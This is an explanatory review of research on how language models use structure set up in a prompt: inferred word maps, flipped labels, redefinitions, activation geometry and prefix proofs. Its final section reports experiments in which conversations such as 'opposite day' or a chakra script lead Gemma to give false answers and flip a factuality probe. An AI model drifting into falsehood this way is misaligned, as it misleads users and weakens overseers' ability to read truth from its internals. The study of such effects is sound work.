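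That may be too strong. When the model continues a walk, the current token is the last word visited, and an induction circuit can look up what followed that word earlier. When the model starts a new reply, the current token is a formatting marker, so the model first has to retrieve the last word of the walk. The failure could lie in that retrieval. Lepori and colleagues also inferred inertness here from low accuracy, without intervening on the activations. Of the four commercial models they tested, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash did reasonably well on the same task.

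### Two steps to the right of a pear

In their second task, adaptive world modelling, the prompt begins with a walk. It then gives a few pairs of words related by one rule, such as "two steps down", and the model has to apply the rule to a new word. The pairs are necessary because a walk doesn't determine which way is down. Every step would still be valid if the whole map were rotated.

A prompt from a follow-up study by Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, shows what the task involves. The rule is two steps to the right, and the words are sixteen fruits (counting cucumber as one) on a four-by-four grid. The model sees a walk of 48 words and then six pairs: peach goes to apple, lime to fig, citrus to strawberry, berry to banana, prune to tomato, and lemon to cherry. It has to say where pear goes. The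 walk and the pairs together are enough to reconstruct the map, except for one fruit that the walk never reached:

$$\begin{array}{cccc}
\text{peach} & \text{citrus} & \text{apple} & \text{strawberry}\\
\text{lemon} & \text{lime} & \text{cherry} & \text{fig}\\
\text{pear} & \text{berry} & \text{cucumber} & \text{banana}\\
\text{prune} & \text{plum} & \text{tomato} & ?
\end{array}$$

The answer is cucumber. A model can't find it by copying, because "pear" occurs only once in the walk, with "lemon" on both sides. The walk never goes from pear to berry or from lemon to lime, so the shortest route to cucumber using only steps in the walk is six steps long.

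However, solving the problem doesn't require the whole map. Moving every word two steps to the right keeps neighbours together. Pear is next to lemon, and lemon goes to cherry, so the answer must be next to cherry. In the walk, the words next to cherry are lime, fig, cucumber and apple. Fig and apple are already the answers for other words. Lime is an input, and no word in the examples is both an input and an answer, so only cucumber is left.

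An even simpler method doesn't use the walk. The six pairs and the question use thirteen of the sixteen words, which leaves cucumber, plum and the missing fruit. A random guess among these three is right a third of the time.

Open models got about 40 percent right on four-by-four grids with both one-step and two-step rules, which looks poor compared with what simple shortcuts would score. For the two-step rule, Lepori and colleagues also gave six examples, so elimination alone would have scored 33 percent. For the one-step rule, they calculate that picking any word that was next to the input in the walk would also score 33 percent. Choosing a neighbour that no example had already used as an answer would raise this to about 59 percent, so the models didn't even combine these two shortcuts reliably.

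When Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models scored above 75 percent on four-by-four grids with both rules. The open models could apply "two steps down" to a map the prompt described, but seldom to one they had to infer, so learning the rule wasn't the main difficulty.

Lepori and colleagues found a possible reason in the activations, which matched the map less well when the same words appeared in the example pairs than when they appeared in the walk. They take this as evidence that the models didn't carry the representation over to the new task. But if the map came from attention heads mixing in the previous word, it would also fade as soon as the walk ended, because the previous word is always a neighbour in the walk but not in the pairs.

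### Seeing that the two parts belong together

The models might have had a usable map but not applied it to the pairs, because nothing in the prompt indicates that the two are related. A person could miss the connection too. Lepori and colleagues tested this explanation by showing the open models three rounds of the task before the question, each with a walk of 500 words on a five-by-five grid and three example pairs. Performance was still poor, so they rejected the explanation.

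Three rounds may have been too few to make the connection clear. They also used the same words in the same places, so together they were effectively one longer problem. Matsutani and colleagues gave models up to 32 worked demonstrations, each with the words in new positions, a new walk and a correct answer. All nine models they tested did better. They improved even when the maps in the demonstrations had a different shape from the one in the question, so the improvement didn't come only from familiarity with one layout.

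Three of the nine were commercial models from 2026: GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. Matsutani and colleagues told them to reply with a single word, turned their reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, and limited replies to sixteen tokens. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80 percent on this task.

Some of the improvement came from elimination. To measure how much, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroys the map but keeps the same words. Three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters did nearly as well with the shuffled walk as with the real one, so they were mostly learning to eliminate words. The commercial models did clearly worse with the shuffled walk. On two of the maps, Matsutani and colleagues also looked only at cases where a model chose one of the three remaining words. With demonstrations, models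 picked the right one more than a third of the time, and the commercial models improved substantially as the number of demonstrations grew.

So the objection was at least partly right. Once they have seen what the walk is for, some models can use its structure for a different task without writing anything out. The best evidence is GPT-6.1-Terra's score. Elimination can't explain 80 percent. Copying the answer from two places before or after the input word in the walk can't explain it either, because Matsutani and colleagues left out questions where that would work. But a high score doesn't show that the model has a map. It might be using something like the argument about lemon and cherry, which needs only a few neighbours at a time.

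Demonstrations of this kind also help with less artificial tasks. Matsutani and colleagues report gains on web navigation, choosing legal moves in the board game Othello, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. The models seldom solved a whole ARC-AGI puzzle, so the researchers counted the correct cells in each grid.

### What changes when a model starts using the map

Better maps don't explain the improvement. Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish pairs of neighbouring words from other pairs. In layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, it ranked a random neighbouring pair above a random non-neighbouring one 78 percent of the time with no demonstrations and 76 percent with sixteen, compared with 50 percent by chance.

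The demonstrations did change where the map was. In the model's last layer, the two directions that best recovered the map without demonstrations had an overlap of only 0.19 with the best two after 16 demonstrations, where 1 means the same plane. The overlap between 16 and 32 demonstrations was 0.88, so the plane had almost stopped changing. The activations for the words in the example pairs also came to match the map better, reversing the fading that Lepori and colleagues observed. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that demonstrations move the map into directions that later computation can use.

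To test whether the models use those directions, they erased them from the activations for the final walk, then trained a new probe and erased what it found, twenty times over. For comparison, they erased the same number of random directions, with changes of the same size. The table gives the resulting fall in the log-probability of the correct answer for Qwen3-4B on the four-by-four grid:

| Directions erased | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
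|---|---|---|
| Map directions | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Random directions | 0.221 | 0.052 |

The map directions matter more, relative to the random directions, after the demonstrations. Matsutani and colleagues found this pattern in all fifteen combinations of three Qwen3 models and five maps, and it was statistically significant in twelve. They take this as evidence that demonstrations lead the model to use the map more, though still only partly.

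The table supports a weaker claim than that conclusion. Erasing the map did about as much damage after sixteen demonstrations as before, and the difference arose because erasing random directions did much less. Random erasures became less harmful in all fifteen combinations, whereas erasing the map became more harmful in only eight. The demonstrations may have made the models more robust to any disturbance of the walk, while their reliance on the map changed little. The original interpretation fits the 14-billion-parameter model better, since erasing the map had a larger effect after demonstrations on all five of its maps.

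The erasure also left much of the map for the model to use. After twenty rounds, a new probe on layer 20 of Qwen3-4B still ranked neighbouring pairs higher 68 to 70 percent of the time. Researchers outside the companies can't repeat the experiment on the commercial models, which are best at reusing the structure, because those models' activations aren't public.

### Writing the map out

Reasoning models can also use a map by describing it in their chain of thought and reading the description back. In their third experiment, Lepori and colleagues tested adaptive world modelling in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, letting the models reason before they answered. The prompts contained walks of 1,500 words for grids and 1,500 neighbouring pairs for lines.

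Some of the models had moderate success on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. One can build a line in writing by joining pairs end to end, but a grid requires placing words in two dimensions so that all the connections fit at once. When Lepori and colleagues stated the coordinates in the prompt, the two Gemini models scored at or near the maximum. Stating only the size of the grid and that the examples mapped one position to another improved performance but did not make it perfect.

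These results show that the Gemini models could do every step except work out an accurate layout from the walk. They did well but not perfectly when asked what structure lay behind a walk, even though Lepori and colleagues accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size and didn't check where the words were. All four models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the collapse on grids shouldn't be taken as a limit on today's reasoning models.

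Limiting or removing reasoning had mixed effects. Lepori and colleagues could turn it off in Flash, but could only cut it to 128 tokens in Pro. Pro often did worse at both continuing the sequence and adaptive world modelling, while Flash did much better in many cases, especially at continuing sequences from lines. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its hidden representations instead of faulty written reasoning. Copying would also explain the improvement on lines, where the model can always copy a neighbour of the current word and a wrong theory about the sequence can only make its answers worse.

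Pro's result supports the idea that text gives the model a second way to use structure that it can't use directly from its activations. But if a model writes "lemon is left of lime", we can't tell whether the hidden map contributed to the sentence, because the model could have looked back at the walk and reasoned about which words occurred together.

The benefit of writing out steps is clearer in a study where the prompt states the order outright. In *Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026), the prompt redefines the order of the weekdays, and the model has to name the day that comes a given number of steps after another. The activations of the two largest models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, matched the new order. Without reasoning, the larger open models answered one-step questions perfectly but did worse with more steps. Across all questions of one to six steps, the two largest scored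 57 and 44 percent, but they scored 100 and 99 percent when the prompt told them to work through the order one step at a time.

David and Fomin also replaced the activations for the day in the question with those for another day. In the largest Gemma model, the answer was then always the day that follows the substituted day, in the new order if the prompt had redefined the week and in the ordinary order if it hadn't. They conclude that the model uses a map that the context has set up.

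However, the prompt listed the days in their new order, so a model could find the next day by looking up the replacement day in that list and copying the one after it. This would also explain why one-step questions were easy and multi-step questions were hard. Writing out each step splits a five-step question into five one-step questions. David and Fomin acknowledge that their experiment shows the day is causal but not which part of the geometry, if any, carries the order.

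In more realistic tasks, models also do worse when they must infer structure than when the prompt states it. In *CL-bench*, whose tasks depend on new knowledge in the prompt, ten leading models of early 2026 solved 17.2 percent of tasks on average. The average fell to 11.8 percent in the category where they had to work out laws from experimental data or reason within a simulated environment. In the other three categories, the prompt supplies the knowledge, rules or procedures. The gap remained even though the models had reasoning switched on and could work through the tasks in writing. Many failures occurred because the models ignored material in the prompt.

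### Whether better geometry goes with better answers

Lepori and colleagues and Matsutani and colleagues both found cases in which accuracy changed a lot while the geometry stayed the same. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports a task in which geometry and accuracy did vary together. The model saw invented words whose meaning for the task depended on a hidden context. It made the inference that the context allowed in some sessions but not in others. Each word's identity was easy to decode in both kinds of session. In the sessions where the model made the inference, the hidden context was easier to decode and its direction was more consistent across words.

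This shared direction comes closer to supporting the revision view than a grid in a plot does, because a later layer could read the context from it for any word. But the comparison is between sessions, so it doesn't establish that the shared direction caused the inference.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, asked whether any one geometric change accompanies improvement across different kinds of task. They treated the activations for successive tokens as points on a path, $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, with steps $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$. The curvature at each point is the angle between one step and the next:

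$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1} \cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right)$$

A path has straightened if its average curvature is lower in a later layer than in the first. A straighter path should make the next point easier to predict by extending the line.

In Gemma 2 27B, walks on a six-by-six grid became straighter as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and the model increasingly favoured valid next words over invalid ones. The two trends had a correlation of 0.87, but this was calculated from averages at only five context lengths, and almost anything that grows with context would correlate with both.

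Showing the model the exact test sequence earlier in the prompt made almost no difference, and Hosseini and colleagues argue from this that the model wasn't relying only on copying. But a walk of 1,024 steps already crosses each of the grid's 60 connections about seventeen times on average, so one more example of each would hardly help a copying circuit either.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain by copying. Each position on a hidden four-by-four grid had four words, such as four foods or four animals, and one of them appeared at random each time the walk reached that position. Hosseini and colleagues withheld some word pairings between neighbouring positions, so a particular food might never come just before a particular animal, even though other food-animal pairs appeared. The model still favoured the withheld words over invalid ones, though less strongly than words it had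 seen in sequence, and the path through these new transitions also became straighter.

This goes beyond repeating pairs from the prompt, but training helped the model because the words at each position belonged to a familiar category. A circuit that matches similar words as well as identical ones could treat one food like another and predict an animal. If the four words at each position had nothing in common, the model would have to learn the groups from the walk, and success would be much stronger evidence for revision.

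Hosseini and colleagues found no such link between straightening and learning when the prompt consisted of separate questions and answers. With countries and their capitals, the path through the formatting between question and answer became straighter as examples accumulated, but the path through the answer itself didn't change. With riddles, the answer's path was less straight after eight examples than with none. They conclude that models use different strategies for different kinds of context. They tested only Gemma 2. They also didn't alter the geometry, so even on the grids, better prediction could have caused the straighter path, rather than the reverse.

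## How far training limits what context can change

Most words in the map experiments had no strong connections to each other, so the prompt's structure had little to override. A harder test uses a prompt that contradicts something the model learned thoroughly, or that relies on a distinction the model hardly makes. The fixed-base view predicts that the model will have difficulty in both cases.

### A week in the wrong order

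Park and colleagues placed the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from it. At first the model predicted days that are neighbours in the ordinary week. It soon did this much less often, and with more examples its predictions came to follow the new ring.

The activations changed less than the answers did. The first two principal components still showed the ordinary order of the week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth, where the Dirichlet energy fell. Park and colleagues conclude that the new structure is present but can't dominate the learned one.

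However, a component with less variance can still have more influence on the output. Park and colleagues tested the influence of components by altering them in the experiment with unrelated words, but not in the one with weekdays, so we don't know whether the weekday answers depended on the third and fourth components.

Neighbour mixing could also produce this arrangement. For example, a new ring might link each day to the days two away from it, in the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday and back to Monday. If attention heads add the mean of each day's two neighbours to its vector, the circle for the ordinary week shrinks to 0.78 times its size and the circle for the new ring grows to 1.62 times its size. This multiplies the ratio of the new circle's variance to the old one's by 4.4. If training gave the ordinary week's circle more than 4.4 times the variance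 of the new one, the ordinary week still occupies the first two principal components, even if a copying circuit produces the right answer every time.

A successful revision also may not have to erase the old order of the days. Someone who learns a game in which Wednesday follows Monday still knows the ordinary week.

### Teaching a model to call good reviews bad

A prompt can also contradict training by flipping the labels in its examples, so that positive reviews are labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports an early test of this. Answers were scored against the true labels, so a model that fully adopted the flipped labels would score 0 percent, and one that guessed would score 50 percent on a task with two labels. The largest models scored well below chance. GPT-3 models fell only to chance, which means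 they stopped using the labels' ordinary meanings without adopting the new ones.

According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), training models to follow instructions made them worse at adopting flipped labels in a prompt. Further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored this ability, although none of those examples had flipped labels. Training therefore partly determines how far a prompt can override what a model has learned.

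Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and reported a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This sounds like strong evidence for the fixed-base view, but the result follows from the definition. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $y^*(x)$ the true label and $\phi$ the rule that flips labels, the override rate is

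$$P\big[f(x) = y^*(x) \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = \phi(y^*(x))\big]$$

The flipped label always differs from the true one, so a model that gave the flipped label every time would score zero against the true labels.

Eight examples with flipped labels disrupted the labels' old meanings for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but did not establish the new ones. With no examples, the model correctly classified 90.4 percent of the film reviews in one dataset and 92.4 percent in another. After the eight flipped examples, it gave the flipped label for 52.6 and 51.6 percent of them, which is about chance. When it sorted news stories into four topics after seeing flipped examples, it gave the flipped label 20.8 percent of the time and the true one 43.9 percent.

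The prompts contradicted themselves by telling the model to classify each review's sentiment and then showing it wrong classifications. Eight examples may also have been too few, because the effect was still growing. On the film reviews, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used the same Llama model for their main experiments, with up to 128 examples. They also tested sentences from financial news with three permuted labels. The model did adopt the new labels, but it needed many more examples than for the other behaviours they studied. They treat the prompt as evidence that shifts the odds between the ordinary labelling and the flipped one. After $N$ examples, the log odds in favour of the flipped labelling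 are

$$b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the model's starting preference from training, which is negative if it favours the ordinary labels. The weight of the evidence is $\gamma$, and $\alpha$ reduces the value of each further example. The two labellings are equally likely after $N = (-b/\gamma)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ examples. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a starting preference twice as strong would require four times as many examples.

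Bigelow and colleagues' predictions, which also covered the effects of steering, correlated at 0.96 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. On this account, a strong learned meaning delays an override but doesn't prevent it. The account still fits the fixed-base view, because it assumes that the model learned both possibilities in training and that the prompt only changes their odds.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) reports that even models with about a billion parameters can learn flipped labels from examples. The evidence is that the models scored higher with examples than without them. But a model given no examples uses the ordinary labels, so every input it classifies correctly is marked wrong under the flipped labels. Its score would therefore also rise if the examples only made its answers random.

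A prompt can also change a model's answers without telling it to reverse anything. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), Liu showed six base models of up to 8 billion parameters a prompt with eight examples, all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Their accuracy was at most 12 percent, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the examples had both labels. Liu then applied the output matrix of Llama-3.2-1B to its intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens. At layers 9 to 11 of 16, "dog" scored higher than "cat" almost every time, but by layer 14 it never did. Liu concludes that the model works out the right answer and later layers override it.

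If so, the prompt changed the answer without changing the underlying concept, which would favour the fixed-base view. But the questions Liu scored all described dogs, so a layer that favoured "dog" for every input would also be scored as correct. And when the examples had both labels, the lens accuracy still fell from about 100 to 49 percent in the later layers, so something other than the identical labels caused much of the decline.

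### Redefining a word outright

A prompt can state a new meaning directly instead of relying on examples. One task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) told models to redefine π as 462 and then asked for its first digit. The smallest model in every series scored above chance, but the largest model scored at or below chance in over half of the series. This result is consistent with the hypothesis that larger models are more confident in ordinary definitions, which makes those definitions harder to override.

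The best current models no longer have this problem. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested three recent models on 1,244 of these redefinition questions. GPT-6-astra used the new meaning on 99.8 percent of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0 percent, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0 percent. With the redefinitions removed, both GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98 percent of the time, so they had learned the ordinary meanings and could override them when the prompt gave new ones.

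Learned meanings can still influence how a model interprets a word that the context has redefined. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) redefined 150 familiar Mandarin nouns and asked nine models to translate sentences that contained them. For example, a prompt might redefine the word for "programmer" to mean "apple", then give a sentence about ripeness or about employment. The models used only the new meaning in 75 percent of their translations overall, with 86 percent when the sentence suited the new meaning and 64 percent when it suited the old one.

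The models adopted new meanings for 71 percent of the most common words and 79 percent of the least common. The fixed-base view predicts a difference in this direction, since the models have had more training on the common words. But the rate varied far more between models, from 25 percent for DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 98 percent for Gemma-3-27B. In each of the four families that Wu and colleagues compared, the larger model adopted the new meanings more often.

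Even when the prompt told the models to rely on their knowledge of Mandarin and ignore any new rule, they still used the new meaning 60 percent of the time. But a model can do this without a new concept, because an attention head can copy the English word "apple" from the prompt.

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested how stable a new meaning is by giving Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 870 redefinitions made from 30 words. For example, the prompt might tell the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, a redefinition raised the new word's probability from 0 to 59 percent and lowered the ordinary word's from 18 to 2 percent.

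They then added one sentence between the redefinition and the text to complete. In the example, the effects would be:

| Added sentence | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|
| Uses "letter" where "mouse" belongs | Almost none |
| Uses "mouse" where "letter" belongs | The model prefers "mouse" again |
| Uses "mouse" in its ordinary sense | The model prefers "mouse" again |
| Uses "letter" in its ordinary sense | "Letter" becomes less likely, but "mouse" hardly recovers |

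Without a redefinition, these sentences had little effect. A sentence that used "letter" in place of "mouse" even made "mouse" slightly more likely. A single sentence could therefore undo a meaning given in the prompt but barely affected one learned in training. This suggests that the new meaning depended on how the model processed the whole prompt and had not replaced the old one. A person might also take an ordinary use of "mouse" as a sign that the game was over, so the model's return to the old meaning isn't necessarily a failure. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested only one model, an older one, and didn't examine its activations.

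The revision view also requires the model to draw conclusions that the definition doesn't spell out. Wu and Xiao tested this with an invented vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Each question asked about a consequence of a term's local meaning. Without the definitions, the models made the most mistakes on familiar words with new meanings:

| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
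|---|---|---|
| Familiar word, new meaning | 44.2% wrong | 36.5% wrong |
| Invented word | 25.3% wrong | 12.7% wrong |
| Familiar word, usual meaning | 14.8% wrong | 4.2% wrong |

A wrong meaning for a word did more harm than no meaning. The definitions raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy across all the questions from 70 to 97 percent. Wu and Xiao also found that accuracy rose from 62 to 91 percent on 180 questions where the definition's wording didn't single out any answer, so the model wasn't just matching words. But it could have substituted the definition for the word each time and reasoned from there, which is consistent with the fixed-base view.

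In real commercial contracts, giving models the definitions fixed only about half of their errors. One contract used "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit, and the model had to decide whether a distributor must report misuse of a similar name that wasn't listed. GPT-5.6-terra got this wrong without the definition and right with it. Some of the errors that remained on other contract questions may reflect problems with the official answers. When two other models checked a sample of 20 contract questions against the sources, both agreed with the official answer on only 13.

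### Distinctions that training left faint

Common words and sentiment labels have strong learned meanings. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, asked what happens when a task depends on something the model represents only weakly. They ran models on short sentences about right and wrong and averaged each sentence's activations to get a vector $h$. Then they chose a direction $w$ and labelled the sentence

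$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot h > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For $w$ they used principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512 of the sentence vectors. The sentences differ most along component 1 and very little along component 512. They also used the direction that best separated the sentences by the dataset's moral labels.

Each prompt contained 500 sentences, and the model had to predict each label from the sentences and labels before it. Xiong and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and took directions from five layers of each. They ran every prompt a second time with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, so a model couldn't gain from a preference for one digit.

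The models learned the moral direction and components 1 to 8 fairly well and improved with more examples, but they hardly learned components 32, 128 and 512. Xiong and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't a general-purpose algorithm and that the geometry a model acquires in training limits what it can learn from a prompt.

To study that geometry, they treated the final-layer activations for sentences with each label as a cloud of points. Manifold capacity measures how easily a flat boundary can separate the two clouds. For each cloud $c$, one draws a random vector $g$, which defines a boundary, and finds the nearest vector $v^*_c(g)$ whose boundary has the whole cloud on the correct side. The capacity $\alpha_c$ comes from the average squared correction:

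$$\frac{1}{\alpha_c} = \mathbb{E}_g\,\lVert v^*_c(g) - g \rVert^2$$

If the cloud is a single point, a random boundary is already correct half the time, and the squared correction averages 1 the other half. The average is then 0.5, so the capacity is 2. Real clouds need much larger corrections, and the capacities in this study were a few hundredths. The overall figure combines the two clouds.

Radius and dimension describe the parts of a cloud that constrain the boundary. The radius is how far those parts spread, and the dimension is roughly how many directions they spread in. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the distance between the clouds' centres with the spread within each cloud, especially the spread towards the other cloud. The correlations with accuracy were:

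| Measure | Eight models, one dataset | Qwen3 4B, five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Dimension | −0.87 | −0.58 |
| Radius | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.71 | 0.34 |

These correlations don't show that the geometry determines accuracy. Labels from component 1 divide the sentences along the direction in which they differ most, so the two groups are easier to separate before the model has learned anything. Separability also increased with the number of examples, but that could be a result of learning rather than its cause, since a model that has worked out the rule may then encode each sentence's label in its activations.

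Xiong and colleagues also ran six simple learning algorithms on the same final-layer activations. The models' answers were closest to those of a prototype learner, which averages the examples with each label and assigns a new sentence to the label with the closer average. More flexible linear learners could get more answers right than the models did, so the activations contained information that the models did not use. The paper doesn't give accuracy figures for these learners, so it's unclear how much better they did on the faint components.

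A prototype learner has trouble with faint distinctions even when the information is present. Suppose sentences vary along two components, with a typical spread of 10 on the wide one and 1 on the narrow one, and the label depends only on the narrow one. After 400 examples, the averages of the two classes differ by about 1.6 along the narrow component and, by chance, typically by about 1 along the wide one. The learner multiplies each difference by a new sentence's position on that component, so the real difference contributes about $1.6 \times 1 = 1.6$ to the decision and the accidental one about $1 \times 10 = 10$. The learner is right only about 55 percent of the time, but it would almost always be right if it first rescaled the components to have equal spread.

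The poor results on component 512 therefore have at least three possible explanations. The models may have no features that respond to it, as the fixed-base view would predict. The signal may be too weak for the models' features to pick up, and Xiong and colleagues describe component 512 as having little signal. Or the models may learn from examples in a way that favours large differences.

The number of examples was also a problem. Every model in the study has a 512th component, so each has at least 512 dimensions. In a space that large, some flat boundary will correctly separate almost any set of 500 points, however they are labeled. The examples alone can't determine which boundary is right, so a learner needs some preference among boundaries. Preferring large differences is sensible, because the distinctions a model represents strongly are probably the ones that mattered most in its training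 data.

Amplifying component 512 while the model reads the prompt could separate these explanations. If the model then learned the labels, it must have been able to use the distinction all along. If it still failed with a strong signal, the later layers probably can't read that direction, and the limit would be a gap in the features that training produced.

### What a prompt could do in principle

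Mathematical proofs can distinguish the limits of a particular model from the limits of prompting. Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi proved two results about prefixes that seem to conflict. A prefix consists of vectors that a researcher places before the text, and these vectors don't have to correspond to any words.

In 2023 they showed that a prefix can't change how an attention head divides its attention among the other tokens, as long as those tokens' own activations stay the same. If a head gives "sour" twice as much weight as "green", the prefix takes some attention away from both, but "sour" still gets twice as much as "green". With a prefix of one vector, the head's output is

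$$(1 - \lambda)\,t + \lambda\,p$$

where $t$ is the output without the prefix, $p$ is what the prefix contributes and $\lambda$ is its share of the attention. The prefix can pull the output towards $p$, but it can't make the head prefer "green". Later layers may divide their attention differently, because their inputs have changed.

In 2024 they proved that a long enough prefix can make a single attention head, with suitable fixed matrices, approximate any continuous function. The prefix works as a lookup table and takes nearly all of the attention, so $\lambda$ is close to 1. For example, to approximate a function of an angle, a researcher could add one prefix vector for each degree. Each vector's key would represent the angle, and its value would represent the function's output at that angle. The head then returns roughly the output stored for the closest angle, so a finer table gives a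 better approximation.

The results are compatible because the lookup table draws attention away from the other tokens without redirecting it among them. With many vectors in the prefix, $p$ is also a mixture that depends on the input, so the prefix can shift different inputs in different directions.

The 2024 result rules out the claim that fixed weights allow only a fixed set of functions. But it gives little support to the revision view, because the weights supply only a general lookup procedure and the prefix supplies the whole function. By Rule and Piantadosi's measure, the head contains almost none of the function beforehand.

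Prompts are also more limited than prefixes, because a researcher can choose any vectors for a prefix, while the trained weights determine which vectors a user's words produce. A faint distinction hardly affects how well a query matches a key unless the keys or the head's matrices amplify it. A researcher could choose keys that do this for component 512, but ordinary sentences may never produce such keys, however long the prompt is.

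## What it means when a concept's direction flips during a conversation

Most of the experiments with redefined words and flipped labels judged models by their answers. Researchers can also track a direction inside a model during a conversation and check whether it keeps its meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues did this with a direction for factuality in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). After a few turns of certain conversations, wrong answers scored as more factual than right ones. This could mean that the conversation changed what the model treats as true, but there are at least two other explanations.

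### Measuring a flip

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemma 3 27B. They had another language model draft yes/no questions with known answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave Gemma each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer token. Because they supplied both answers instead of letting Gemma choose one, they could compare how it represents the right and wrong answers to the same question.

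They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear probe, to 90 percent of the general questions and kept the rest for testing. The probe gives each answer $a$ to a question $q$ a score $\phi(q,a)$, the log odds that the answer is factual. The margin adds up how far each right answer $a_i^+$ scores above the wrong answer $a_i^-$:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

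Take the question about sound and a second one, "Can a chakra heal a broken bone?", with made-up scores before and after a conversation about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions:

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, before | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Chakra, before | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Sound, after | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Chakra, after | −2 | 1 | −3 |

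The margin falls from 8 to 2 but stays positive even though the chakra question has flipped, so it makes sense to calculate separate margins for general questions and questions about the conversation's topic, as Lampinen and colleagues did. The margin also doesn't change when all the scores shift equally. If a conversation lowered all four "before" scores by 4, the probe would classify every answer as non-factual, but the margin would still be 8.

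### Opposite day

The simplest conversation that flipped the direction had three turns. The user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed. In one, the model's scripted reply was that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The announcement alone greatly reduced the margin on new science questions, and the examples made it negative. A direction for ethical answers also flipped. Both results appeared in Qwen3 14B too, though with more noise.

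The flip probably doesn't mean that the model's beliefs about astronomy had changed. Developers train chat models to answer truthfully, so in an ordinary prompt the true answer is also the answer the model should give. A probe fitted only to such prompts might be measuring truth or just the expected answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe with opposite-day prompts included, labelling the answers by whether they were actually true. The new direction had to rank true answers higher even when the prompt asked for false ones.

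### Conversations that flip some answers and leave others alone

The researchers used the new direction to follow two longer conversations. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The researchers put both scripts into Gemma's context as if the conversations had happened, though Gemma had written neither.

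In both conversations, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. The flip appeared in nearly every layer where the probe could reliably identify true answers. It also occurred in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, but the 4-billion-parameter one hardly changed.

Gemma's own answers changed in much the same pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
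|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% right | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The consciousness questions are an awkward test of factuality, because nobody has established whether a language model experiences anything. For these questions, "right" means the denial that Gemma usually gives when asked without a prior conversation. The chakra questions have better-established answers, and on those the model went from mostly right to entirely wrong.

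### What the controls rule out

Lampinen and colleagues favour the interpretation that the model represents a role it is playing, such as a spiritual teacher, and that its activations reflect that role. Alternatively, the conversation may have changed what the model represents as true, or the probe may never have measured factuality, only something that usually correlates with it.

Replaying a script had much the same effect as a conversation Gemma took part in, so the flip doesn't depend on Gemma having written the replies. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits the role-playing reading, but it fits the other readings equally well. A transformer computes the same activations for the same tokens whoever wrote them, so there was little reason to expect a large difference.

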